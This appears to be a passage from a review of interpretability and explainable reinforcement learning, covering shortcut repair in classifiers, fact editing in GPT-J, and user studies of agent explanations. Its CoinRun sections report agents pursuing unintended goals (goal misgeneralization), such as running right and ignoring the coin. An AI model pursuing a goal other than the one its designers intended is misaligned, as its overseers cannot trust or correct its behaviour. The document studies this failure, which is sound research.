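A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time. The edited classifier came close to that rate, although the researchers gave it no labelled example of a female professor or a male nurse. Readable features were essential to this result. When Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with single units, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 units to delete, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

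This is the best evidence among these methods that seeing into a network can make a correction possible when the training data offers no way to learn the difference. However, the test was not blind, because the researchers had planted the fault and judged the features themselves, so they knew to look for gender. The method also depends on the quality of the autoencoders, which are expensive to train for large models, and an unwanted signal could remain in the error term. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) redraws the circuit of this kind of classifier with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, and its diagrams still include error terms that affect the output.

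The last row of the table counts against the need for transparency, because a developer who could get biographies of female professors and male nurses would have done just as well with ordinary training.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a way to use such balanced data that takes little computation. In their pictures of land birds and water birds, only 240 of 4,795 training examples showed a bird against the other type's usual background. Networks trained on similar pictures did poorly on the rarer combinations. But when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same networks, including one trained without any such mismatches, were right about 94% of the time even on the type of bird they classified less accurately. The networks had learned to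 recognise birds, but their last layer, which combines the features into a prediction, gave too much weight to the background.

The researchers therefore replace only the network's last layer, training the new one on a small set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. This takes minutes on a single graphics processor and doesn't require anyone to interpret any part of the network.

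| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether two sentences contradict each other, agree or neither | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups such as Muslims or women | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

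The average falls because the shortcut gives the right answer for most examples in these collections. A developer who watched only the average would conclude that the repair had damaged the model.

Last-layer retraining lets a developer correct a network without searching it for the cause of the fault, because Kirichenko and colleagues had already found where such faults tend to lie. It doesn't help the developer notice the fault, because assembling a balanced set requires knowing that background or gender is the shortcut and labeling examples accordingly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that many repair methods rely on prior knowledge of the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a follow-up by Qiu and colleagues that needs no balanced set. It gives more weight to held-back training examples that the model gets wrong, which can work only if the data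 contains some examples that contradict the shortcut.

The method can also leave part of the fault in place. On artificial images, it failed when the shortcut was very simple, the intended feature was complex, and the two always agreed in training, because the network had not learned the intended feature well enough. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy for the worst group but that the models remained susceptible to shortcuts, so better accuracy for that group does not prove that a model has stopped using the shortcut.

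### Locating a fact and editing it

It seems obvious that knowing where a fault sits in a model should help an engineer to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. Given the start of a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original activity of a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

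tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If the probability rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.461/0.922 = 0.5, which suggests that those layers carry much of the information.

Next, they used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best for facts with a large tracing effect at the edited layer. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at the layer ROME normally edits and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

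ROME edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation when the researchers used other editing methods, erased or strengthened facts, or measured success on reworded prompts. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, so a change in one can override what the others contain.

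The experiment shows that locating a cause doesn't reliably identify the best place to change the model, at least for simple facts in models of this size. Locating causes can still be useful. Tracing had helped earlier researchers decide which word's representation to edit, and Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point. They conclude that finding where information travels is a different problem from finding where a change works best. This may explain why Marks and colleagues had more success. They measured how switching off each feature affected the classifier's output, and then switched off the features they didn't want.

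### Whether opacity blocks correction

The most accurate models in the pneumonia project of the 1990s were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew several ways to remove this pattern. They could leave patients with asthma out of the training data, drop asthma as a feature, or relabel those patients as high-risk. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients despite its lower accuracy.

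According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could repair the asthma fault despite the networks' opacity, but the opacity made it hard to know what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive more aggressive care, and a network could then have learned to send them home. The readable rules had exposed a problem in the data that affected every model trained on it, so a team could in principle use a readable model to find faults and then repair them in an opaque one. But the networks were more accurate than the rules, so they might have learned patterns that the rules did not contain.

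The third claim is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can correct an opaque model. Developers can correct one when they know the fault and can collect examples that contradict it, and they can use the same examples to check the repair. Without such examples, correction is slower and more expensive, and the model may score well on a test only because the test data has the same fault. Because of this uncertainty, the pneumonia team gave up its most accurate models.

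## Why a reinforcement learning agent is harder to explain than a classifier

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) points out that a classifier's network and an agent's both take in many features and return one output, so a method that needs only inputs and outputs can run on either. An agent is harder to explain because of how it learns and what its actions lead to.

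### Sequences without right answers

A classifier's training examples are normally independent of each other, whereas each of an agent's states depends on earlier ones. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent on a grid that has to pick up a key of any colour and take it to the lock of the same colour. If the agent steps right because it picked up the blue key earlier and the blue lock is on the right, a user who looks only at the current square can't see why.

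An agent's actions come without labels, so the training algorithm has to determine which of many earlier actions earned a reward. This is called the credit assignment problem. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, say that so few articles explained agents because of this problem, delayed rewards and the dependence between data points.

A single action may barely change a reinforcement learning agent's return. Suppose the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, the discount factor is 0.999, and the agent gets there on the 101st step. The return is 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.05. If the agent wastes its first step and arrives one step later, the return is 10 × 0.999¹⁰¹ ≈ 9.04. The difference is only 0.1%, so a developer who looks at returns will hardly notice the mistake.

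The reasons for an action can include events that never happen. In another of Gajcin and Dusparic's examples, the quickest route crosses ice, which carries a small risk of a large penalty. Suppose the risk is 2% and the penalty is 50, so crossing loses 1 point of reward on average, while a detour loses 1.5. The agent crosses because the expected loss is smaller, but neither figure is visible on the grid.

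An agent's choices also determine which states it meets. A classifier's answer to one picture has no effect on the next picture, but an agent that always turns left at a junction never sees what is on the right. Its policy still assigns an action to every state on the right, but training may never have tested those actions. Retraining the agent to repair one fault may lead it into those states and expose other faults that had no effect before.

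### The goal an agent learns

An agent can also learn a goal other than the one its reward expresses. In a corridor of seven squares, suppose an agent starts on square 4 and earns 10 for reaching a coin that always lies on square 7, at the right end. It could learn to go right or to go to the coin. With a discount factor of 0.9, both policies reach the coin on the third step and earn 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. They choose the same action on every square, so no test in such a corridor can distinguish them. If someone moves the coin to square 2, going to the coin earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, while going right earns nothing.

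Going right is a shortcut, like relying on the source tag in the horse pictures. An explanation of the expected consequences would not reveal it, because in the original corridor a policy of going right and a policy of seeking the coin both reach the coin in three steps.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of failure in trained agents. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended, as in the corridor. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one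 can do by accident.

To tell the two failures apart, they compare how well two hypotheses account for the path τ that the agent took:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first formula assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal R, and the second that it is following some rule d that has no goal. The weights η are the plausibility assigned to each goal or rule beforehand. If the agent earns little reward but p_agent is larger than p_device, it is probably pursuing a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues tested this on artificial paths across a 20 × 20 grid. The probability of goal pursuit was 99.99% for paths that led straight to the goal's old position and about 7% for mostly random wandering. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for trained agents they had to infer the goal from experiments.

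### The CoinRun experiments

The best-known of these experiments use CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to test how well agents perform on new levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right, the only source of reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, but they generally ignored the coin. Agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned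 to collect them wherever they were.

More varied training doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agents still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. Like retraining a classifier on balanced data, varying the object's position doesn't require anyone to look inside the network, but someone has to suspect that position is the problem.

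A score can make an agent's failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that always moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right wall indefinitely with the coin behind it. Armstrong and colleagues think it may have beaten the simple program only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends.

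They also tested a remedy, a proprietary algorithm called ACE. It compared the training levels with images from 50 new levels, without any reward information for the new ones, and produced two candidate goals that roughly matched "reach the right end" and "get the coin". A person could then pick the intended goal from two example images. After further training towards this goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, without a person's choice, got it in 65.42%. This suggests that showing people candidate goals can help them correct an agent. However, the developers tested their own product on only one game, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

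Langosco and colleagues also investigated what their agent had learned instead of the intended goal. Like many modern agents, it consisted of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the return and guides the actor's training. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it got there. The actor had therefore learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

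Any explanation based on expected returns assumes that the agent acts on its estimates of them. An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value does so, but an actor-critic agent can act differently from what its critic's estimates suggest. A user who read the critic's estimates would have concluded that the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall.

Other agents in the same paper learned goals that would have been hard to predict. One learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Another was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half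 of them. It sometimes tried to reach the keys in the on-screen display of what it had already collected.

### Classifier methods applied to agents

A simple way to reuse a classifier method is to treat the state as the input and the action as the label. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Milani, Topin and colleagues note that many methods for explaining single actions extend work on classifiers in this way. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, researchers have applied saliency maps, LIME and SHAP (which divides an output among the input features) to agents. These methods can show which parts of the current state affected the current action, and can expose some shortcuts, such as an Atari agent's reliance on hint pixels planted by researchers.

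A saliency map covers only the agent's current state. For the agent with the blue key, it might highlight the lock without showing that an earlier move had made this lock the right one. An agent's goal is even harder to identify from a saliency map. When Langosco and colleagues computed saliency maps for the CoinRun critic, the maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They could conclude only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might still matter somewhat. They learned more from the images with and without a coin, and from the permeable wall.

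According to Milani and colleagues, researchers consider saliency maps insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective. Most of the surveyed claims were either stories made up to fit a map or theories that researchers already held and then checked against one.

Some methods for explaining classifiers also rely on a training set, which has no natural equivalent for an agent. Gajcin and Dusparic mention LIME and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to an input that would alter the output, such as what a rejected loan applicant would need to change to be approved. For an agent, the altered state might never occur in play, and an explanation might need to change an earlier action or a goal instead of a feature of the current state.

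Another approach is to train a readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate an opaque policy. This turns the task back into classification, with the policy's actions as labels. Milani and colleagues warn that the copy learns only from states the agent encountered, so it may fail in new ones. In the corridor, a tree with the rule "go to the coin" would describe the wrong goal, yet it would agree with the policy of going right 100% of the time until someone moved the coin.

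The method that carries over best from classifiers to agents is changing the input and observing the result, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag. Moving the coin tests an agent in the same way. This takes more work with an agent because someone has to build a modified environment and let the agent act in it, often for a whole episode (one run from start to finish).

### Five things to explain

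The question "Why did the agent do that?" can be about several things. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) combines the categories of three surveys into five targets of explanation and counts the papers on each.

| Target | Example of a question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the agent take this action at this step? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which steps of this episode decided the outcome? | 11 |
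| Policy | How does the agent generally make decisions? | 192 |
| Objective | What is the agent trying to achieve? | 3 |
| Learning | Why did the policy develop in this way? | 17 |

About nine in ten of these papers deal with policies or single actions, which are close counterparts to a whole classifier and one of its outputs. Fewer than 1% deal with objectives, the issue in the CoinRun example. The exact numbers depend on how people sort the papers. For example, the 2025 survey cited at the beginning counts 13 works on sequences of actions, compared with 11 here.

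An explanation of the whole policy could in principle reveal the agent's objective, so the count of three may be too low. But the corridor shows that even a complete and accurate account of what the policy does in training is not enough to reveal that objective.

### Explaining a pattern

Rachum and colleagues argue that all five targets miss patterns of actions across many episodes, which people often want to explain. For example, a music service might work well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. Each time, the song may be a reasonable choice, so only the frequency needs explaining. An explanation of the whole policy would be too broad because it would also cover the millions of other songs.

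They therefore define a measure of behaviour as any function m that assigns a number to a policy:

m: Π → ℝ

Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the real numbers. A higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating by a self-driving car, their example is

m(π) = average over D of [1 − π(slow down | o)]

where D is a fixed set of situations o in which the car is close to the one ahead, and π(slow down | o) is the probability that the policy slows down. If D contains four situations and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the measure is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9)/4 = 0.5. If retraining raises all four probabilities to 0.9, it falls to 0.1. "Why does the car tailgate?" then becomes "why is m(π) high?"

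The definition reflects four properties that Rachum and colleagues derive from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of dispositions. A behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees and is limited to certain situations. Because it doesn't include the consequences of the actions, developers can calculate measures like this one without running the environment, and can work out how a small change in each network weight would affect them.

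Rachum and colleagues demonstrated this in a driving simulator that rewards speed and keeping right and penalises collisions. Over the first four million steps, the agent learned to slow down and stay in the right lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then began to drive faster and crash more often. The researchers chose six situations in which the agent had steered or accelerated into a crash, and measured how likely it was to do so at each stage of training. They could explain this change without a special method, because the reward for the extra speed outweighed the penalty for the extra crashes. To correct this agent, a developer would have to change the reward. The CoinRun agent failed even though its reward was right, so a developer would have to change its training levels instead.

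The definition has practical difficulties. One policy may overtake when the next car is 20 metres ahead and another when it is 10 metres ahead, so a measure based only on the 20-metre situation would miss the second policy's overtaking. A measure may also include situations that a policy never encounters, in which its choices may be arbitrary. In the corridor, the probability of stepping left when the coin is on the left would distinguish the two policies, but someone would first have to think of putting the coin there. Rachum and colleagues describe how to adapt three existing methods to explain why a measure is high, but they did not build such a method, so nobody yet knows whether these explanations would help people.

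### How large the gap still is

Van der Waa and colleagues wrote in 2018 that little work had made RL agents transparent. Puiutta and Veith still thought so in 2020, and wrote in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that they knew of no earlier overview of the field. Of the 13 methods they selected, only five had been evaluated for how satisfied users were or how useful they found the explanations. Milani and colleagues found 92 candidate papers in 2022 and reviewed 49 of them. Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers more than 250 papers up to 2024 and draws on 12 earlier surveys.

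These figures measure growth only roughly, because Puiutta and Veith did not try to be exhaustive and Saulières includes some work that was never meant to explain anything. Of the 20 works he lists on policies that split a task into sub-tasks, for example, only 12 focus on making the policy interpretable. Even so, few people could now call the methods scarce in absolute terms. Work on classifiers is probably still more extensive, but none of the surveys counts it.

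The number of methods is a poor guide to which questions they answer. Half of the 176 works on policies in Saulières's survey either train a readable policy from the start or fit a readable copy to an opaque one. Someone who already has a large opaque agent can't use the first approach and gets only an approximation of the agent from the second. Saulières also notes that counterfactual explanations are under-represented.

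Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to explain. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) found no standard definition of an explainable agent and no standard way to evaluate explanations. They criticise earlier surveys for borrowing categories from work on classifiers, because those categories leave out rewards and policies, and they propose new ones. Saulières, writing later, still found no agreement on how to classify the methods.

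This problem isn't confined to RL. *Position* (2026), a position paper on explainability research, covers papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. A language model selected and analysed the papers, so the percentages may not be exact, but the difference is large. Without a formal definition of that goal, researchers can't easily tell whether two methods address the same question or which one does so better.

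## Methods that explain a trained agent's choices, tested on people

Researchers have tested several methods for explaining RL agents on people, measuring up to three outcomes: how well participants can describe how the agent works, how well they predict what it will do next, and how much they trust it. A method can succeed on one of these and fail on the others. Most of the agents play simple games and most participants have no training in AI, so the results apply more to users than to the developers who would correct an agent.

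### Which objects mattered

A saliency map that marks single pixels gives only a vague idea of what affected an agent. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made maps of whole objects instead, using the game Ms. Pac-Man. Their program finds the objects on the screen, paints over one of them with the background colour, and has the network calculate the Q-value again. The object's score is the difference:

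w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

Here s is the actual state, sₒ is the same state without the object, and a is the action the agent chose. If the Q-value is 8 with a ghost on the screen and 11 without it, the ghost scores −3 because it lowers the expected return. If painting over a cherry lowers the Q-value from 8 to 6, the cherry scores +2. The map shades each object by its score.

This score covers only the chosen action. Suppose going left has a Q-value of 8 and going right has 6, and removing the ghost raises both by 3. The ghost scores −3, but the agent would go left with or without it, so the ghost doesn't explain the choice. Removing one object at a time can also miss a cause. If two ghosts block the same corridor, removing either one may leave the Q-value unchanged, so both would score 0.

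Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 people. In one task, participants watched a short clip and judged whether a set of maps came from it. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder task, they watched clips that stopped just before a decision and predicted the next move from three still frames. Half the participants saw these frames as screenshots and half as object maps. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, but the difference was not significant.

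The map group, however, saw maps instead of screenshots, so they couldn't see the walls or clear pictures of the objects. The result suggests that a map is about as informative as a screenshot, but it doesn't show how much a map would help people who also had the screenshot. The map group predicted significantly better on two of the ten clips, and the screenshot group did so on one other. In one of the clips where the map group did better, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or carry on down towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, as a human player might, but 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would carry on down.

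Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the explanations people draw from saliency maps by changing the relevant part of an Atari game and observing how the agent responded. The explanations often failed. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses, which people should then test by intervention.

### What the agent stands to gain or lose

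A saliency map gives no reason for preferring one action to another. Reward decomposition gives one by splitting each Q-value into the types of reward that make it up:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Each Q_c is the return the agent can expect from rewards of type c alone. Suppose an agent in a war game can attack a tank or a fort. Attacking the tank has an expected return of +50 for damage to enemies and −30 for damage to allies, a total of 20. Attacking the fort has an expected return of +25 for damage to enemies and 0 for damage to allies, a total of 25, so the agent attacks the fort. Someone who saw only the totals would know that the agent preferred the fort, but not that the expected damage to allies was the reason.

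Unlike most methods in this field, which are post hoc, reward decomposition must be set up before training. Designers divide the reward into types and have the agent learn a value for each type, so the method can't be used on an agent already trained on a single reward number.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested explanations of an agent's choices on 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. The participants followed the agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Each time, they predicted which of four objects it would attack, then saw what it did. One group got no explanation, while the others saw saliency maps, bars for the six types of reward, or both. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

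People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, they found a significant benefit from the reward bars (p = 0.012). The benefit from the saliency maps was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

The predictions did not follow this pattern. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with none predicted best. In one of these cases, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both explanations tried to weigh everything the maps had shown and got it wrong. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other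 three groups combined.

The reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent's estimates. Even for many attacks on enemies, the agent predicted heavy losses from hitting its own allies, although once trained it appeared to attack allies only when it had no other choice. The cause was the training algorithm, SARSA, which estimates returns as if the agent will keep making the random moves it makes while exploring.

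A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the agent attacks at random on 10% of its turns, half of those attacks hit an ally, and each hit carries a penalty of 40. The average penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 per turn. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties for all later turns add up to 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 18. Every action therefore gets a bar of about −18 for damage to allies, even though the random attacks stop when training ends.

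Only eight of the 124 participants pointed out this fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The bars apparently made it possible to notice the fault, but about half of the participants saw them, and roughly seven in eight of those people didn't mention it. They were not looking for faults, and a developer who was looking for them might do better.

### Why one action and not another

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. The method of van der Waa and colleagues answers questions such as why the agent went up and then right instead of going right to the wall and then up. It turns the alternative into a second policy and compares what the two policies lead to:

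1. Add a bonus Q_I to the agent's learned values Q_t for the actions that the user asked about, which gives new values Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a). If going up has a value of 10 and going right has 7, the bonus for going right must be more than 3.
2. Reduce the rewards behind this bonus with distance from the state in question, by the factor e^(−(d/σ)²). The factor is 0.37 at a distance of σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ. The second policy therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and then returns to the agent's normal behaviour.
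3. Simulate both policies with a model of how actions change the environment.
4. Use classifiers to translate the simulated states and outcomes into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and report those that differ.

If the agent's route leads through the forest to the goal and the user's route ends next to the monster, the user learns that the agent accepts going through the forest to avoid the monster. The explanation relies on a simulation, so it will be wrong if the environment model incorrectly predicts how the monster moves.

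Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which one in each pair better helped them understand the agent. Participants tended to prefer explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and more information to less. But the grid was so simple that the best next move was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed pointless. The survey also measured only preferences, and giving people as much information as they want may not help them. In the strategy game, the participants who got the most information were sometimes the worst at predicting the agent.

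Madumal, Miller and colleagues answer the same kind of question with a diagram of causes in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020). A person first draws arrows between the important quantities in a game and labels each arrow with an action. The diagram for the strategy game StarCraft II shows that building supply depots allows the agent to have more units, which can destroy enemy units and buildings. While the agent trains, a regression model learns from the agent's experience how strongly each quantity affects the next.

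A user might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and barracks would be the better choice if it had three. The program compares these two states and gives the explanation that more depots help the agent reach its goal of destroying more units and buildings. To keep the explanation short, the program includes only the first and last links of the causal chain.

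The researchers tested these explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent. Three groups could ask why it had or had not taken an action, and the fourth got no explanations. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, earning 2 points for a right answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
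|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so watching the clips without explanations taught people very little. People shown the causal chain did significantly better than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) and those given the list of variables (p = 0.034). People shown the more detailed version did not do significantly better than either group. This is among the clearest evidence that an explanation can help people predict what an agent will do.

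However, the explanations come mostly from the diagram of the game rather than the agent's network. An agent that built depots in response to an irrelevant cue on the screen could get the same explanation about destroying units. The researchers partly checked for this by testing how well their regression models predicted the agent's actions. The best models were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method handles poorly.

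The method also requires someone to draw the diagram correctly. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, removed this requirement by having a program find the arrows. Experts still choose the quantities, such as the number of units of each type. For each pair of quantities, a statistical model f then estimates how much one affects the other while the remaining quantities x stay the same:

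effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

The value 1 stands for a higher level of the first quantity, and 0 for a lower one. The program draws an arrow only if at least 97.5% of its estimates have the same sign. In one game state, the diagram suggested that barracks would lead to more long-range units, which would reduce the enemy's heavy units. The agent then produced a long-range unit, which destroyed an enemy heavy unit.

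Eight experienced strategy game players each predicted how play would develop, once with a diagram of the current state and once with SHAP scores and access to earlier states. All eight were right with the diagram, and four were right with the SHAP scores and earlier states. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, since the entire difference comes from four answers. One player thought two arrows contradicted each other until the experimenter explained that they showed a trade-off between two types of unit. The researchers also say that the diagrams approximate the agent's behaviour and don't reproduce its internal calculations.

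### Showing the most telling moments

Someone who wants to know an agent's overall strategy may have to watch it for hours, and most of what they see will be uninformative. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

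In an empty corridor, the agent might value Ms. Pac-Man's best action at 20 and her worst at 19, a gap of 1. Next to a ghost, the values might be 20 and 2, a gap of 18, so the summary would include that moment. But the selection relies on the agent's estimates. If the agent hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous, it will assign similar values to all its actions there, and the summary may leave out the moment a developer needs to see.

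*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments in which researchers added other explanations to such summaries. In one, saliency maps did not help people understand agents' strategies better than the selected moments alone, and participants with the maps got 37% of the possible points. In the other, participants who saw decomposed rewards got 60%. The tests were similar but not identical, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

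A complete demonstration can teach people more about an agent's goal than isolated moments can, because it shows which costs the agent accepts. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, uses a formula that states what a viewer can infer from one demonstration:

w · (μ* − μ) ≥ 0

The vector w contains the weights of the different rewards and costs, μ* is how much of each the robot collects on the demonstrated route, and μ is the same for an alternative route. The inequality requires the demonstrated route to be at least as good as the alternative.

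For example, a taxi robot loses 1 point for each step and a further m points for each square of mud, where m is unknown to the viewer. It takes six steps around a square of mud when it could have taken four steps through it. Ignoring discounting, it loses 6 points on its route and would have lost 4 + m on the other, so the viewer can infer that m is at least 2. If it later drives through a square of mud to save five steps, the viewer can infer that m is at most 5. A series of well-chosen demonstrations can thus narrow down the robot's objective.

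People find this kind of inference difficult, and Narayan notes that earlier attempts to teach complicated policies through demonstrations seemed to reach a limit. Narayan had participants correct wrong demonstrations of a robot's behaviour, a technique adapted from mathematics teaching, where students sometimes find and correct mistakes in a worked answer. The results suggest that people remember a policy better over time if they study wrong demonstrations and put their reasoning into words. Participants who worked backward from the robot's behaviour to its rewards made the best predictions, but they chose this approach themselves, so they may have been better at the task anyway.

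### What would have had to be different

A counterfactual image shows how a scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. For example, Ms. Pac-Man may take a detour to a pill because of a nearby ghost or because the agent has not found the shortest route. An image in which the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest route suggests that the ghost was the reason.

Huber and colleagues generate such images much as other programs turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. They first sort game frames by the action the agent chose in each. They then train two networks together. A generator, G, alters a frame s so that it belongs with a different action a′, while a second network judges whether the result looks like a real frame and which action it belongs with. To discourage unnecessary changes, training also penalises the generator if it can't turn the altered frame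 back into the original:

reconstruction loss = average of |s − G(G(s, a′), a)|

In this formula, a is the agent's original action. If G removed both the ghost and an irrelevant cherry, it would have to restore both, so it performs better when it leaves the cherry in place.

To test the images, the researchers trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One was rewarded with the game's normal score, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most; one was rewarded only for eating power pills; and one earned a point for every step it survived. Participants saw five HIGHLIGHTS moments for each agent and earned a point if they identified the object that mattered most to its strategy. People who saw only the selected moments averaged 0.8 out of 3, and people who also saw the counterfactual images averaged 1.65, a significant improvement.

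The researchers recruited 30 people for each group but excluded seven from the group with counterfactual images and none from the group without images. One of their rules excluded people who hadn't looked at any of the counterfactual images, so it could apply only to the first group. The people who remained in that group may therefore have been more attentive, which is a reason for caution in comparing the two groups.

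The other reason is that many of the images were wrong. When the researchers fed the altered frames back to the Pac-Man agents, the agents chose the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time. With images from an older method, they did so only 20% to 28% of the time, yet people who saw those images still scored 1.18. The researchers had predicted that the older method's images would make people do worse than no images, so their one-sided test could not confirm the apparent benefit. If the benefit is real, people can learn which objects matter even when most of the images misrepresent how the agent would act.

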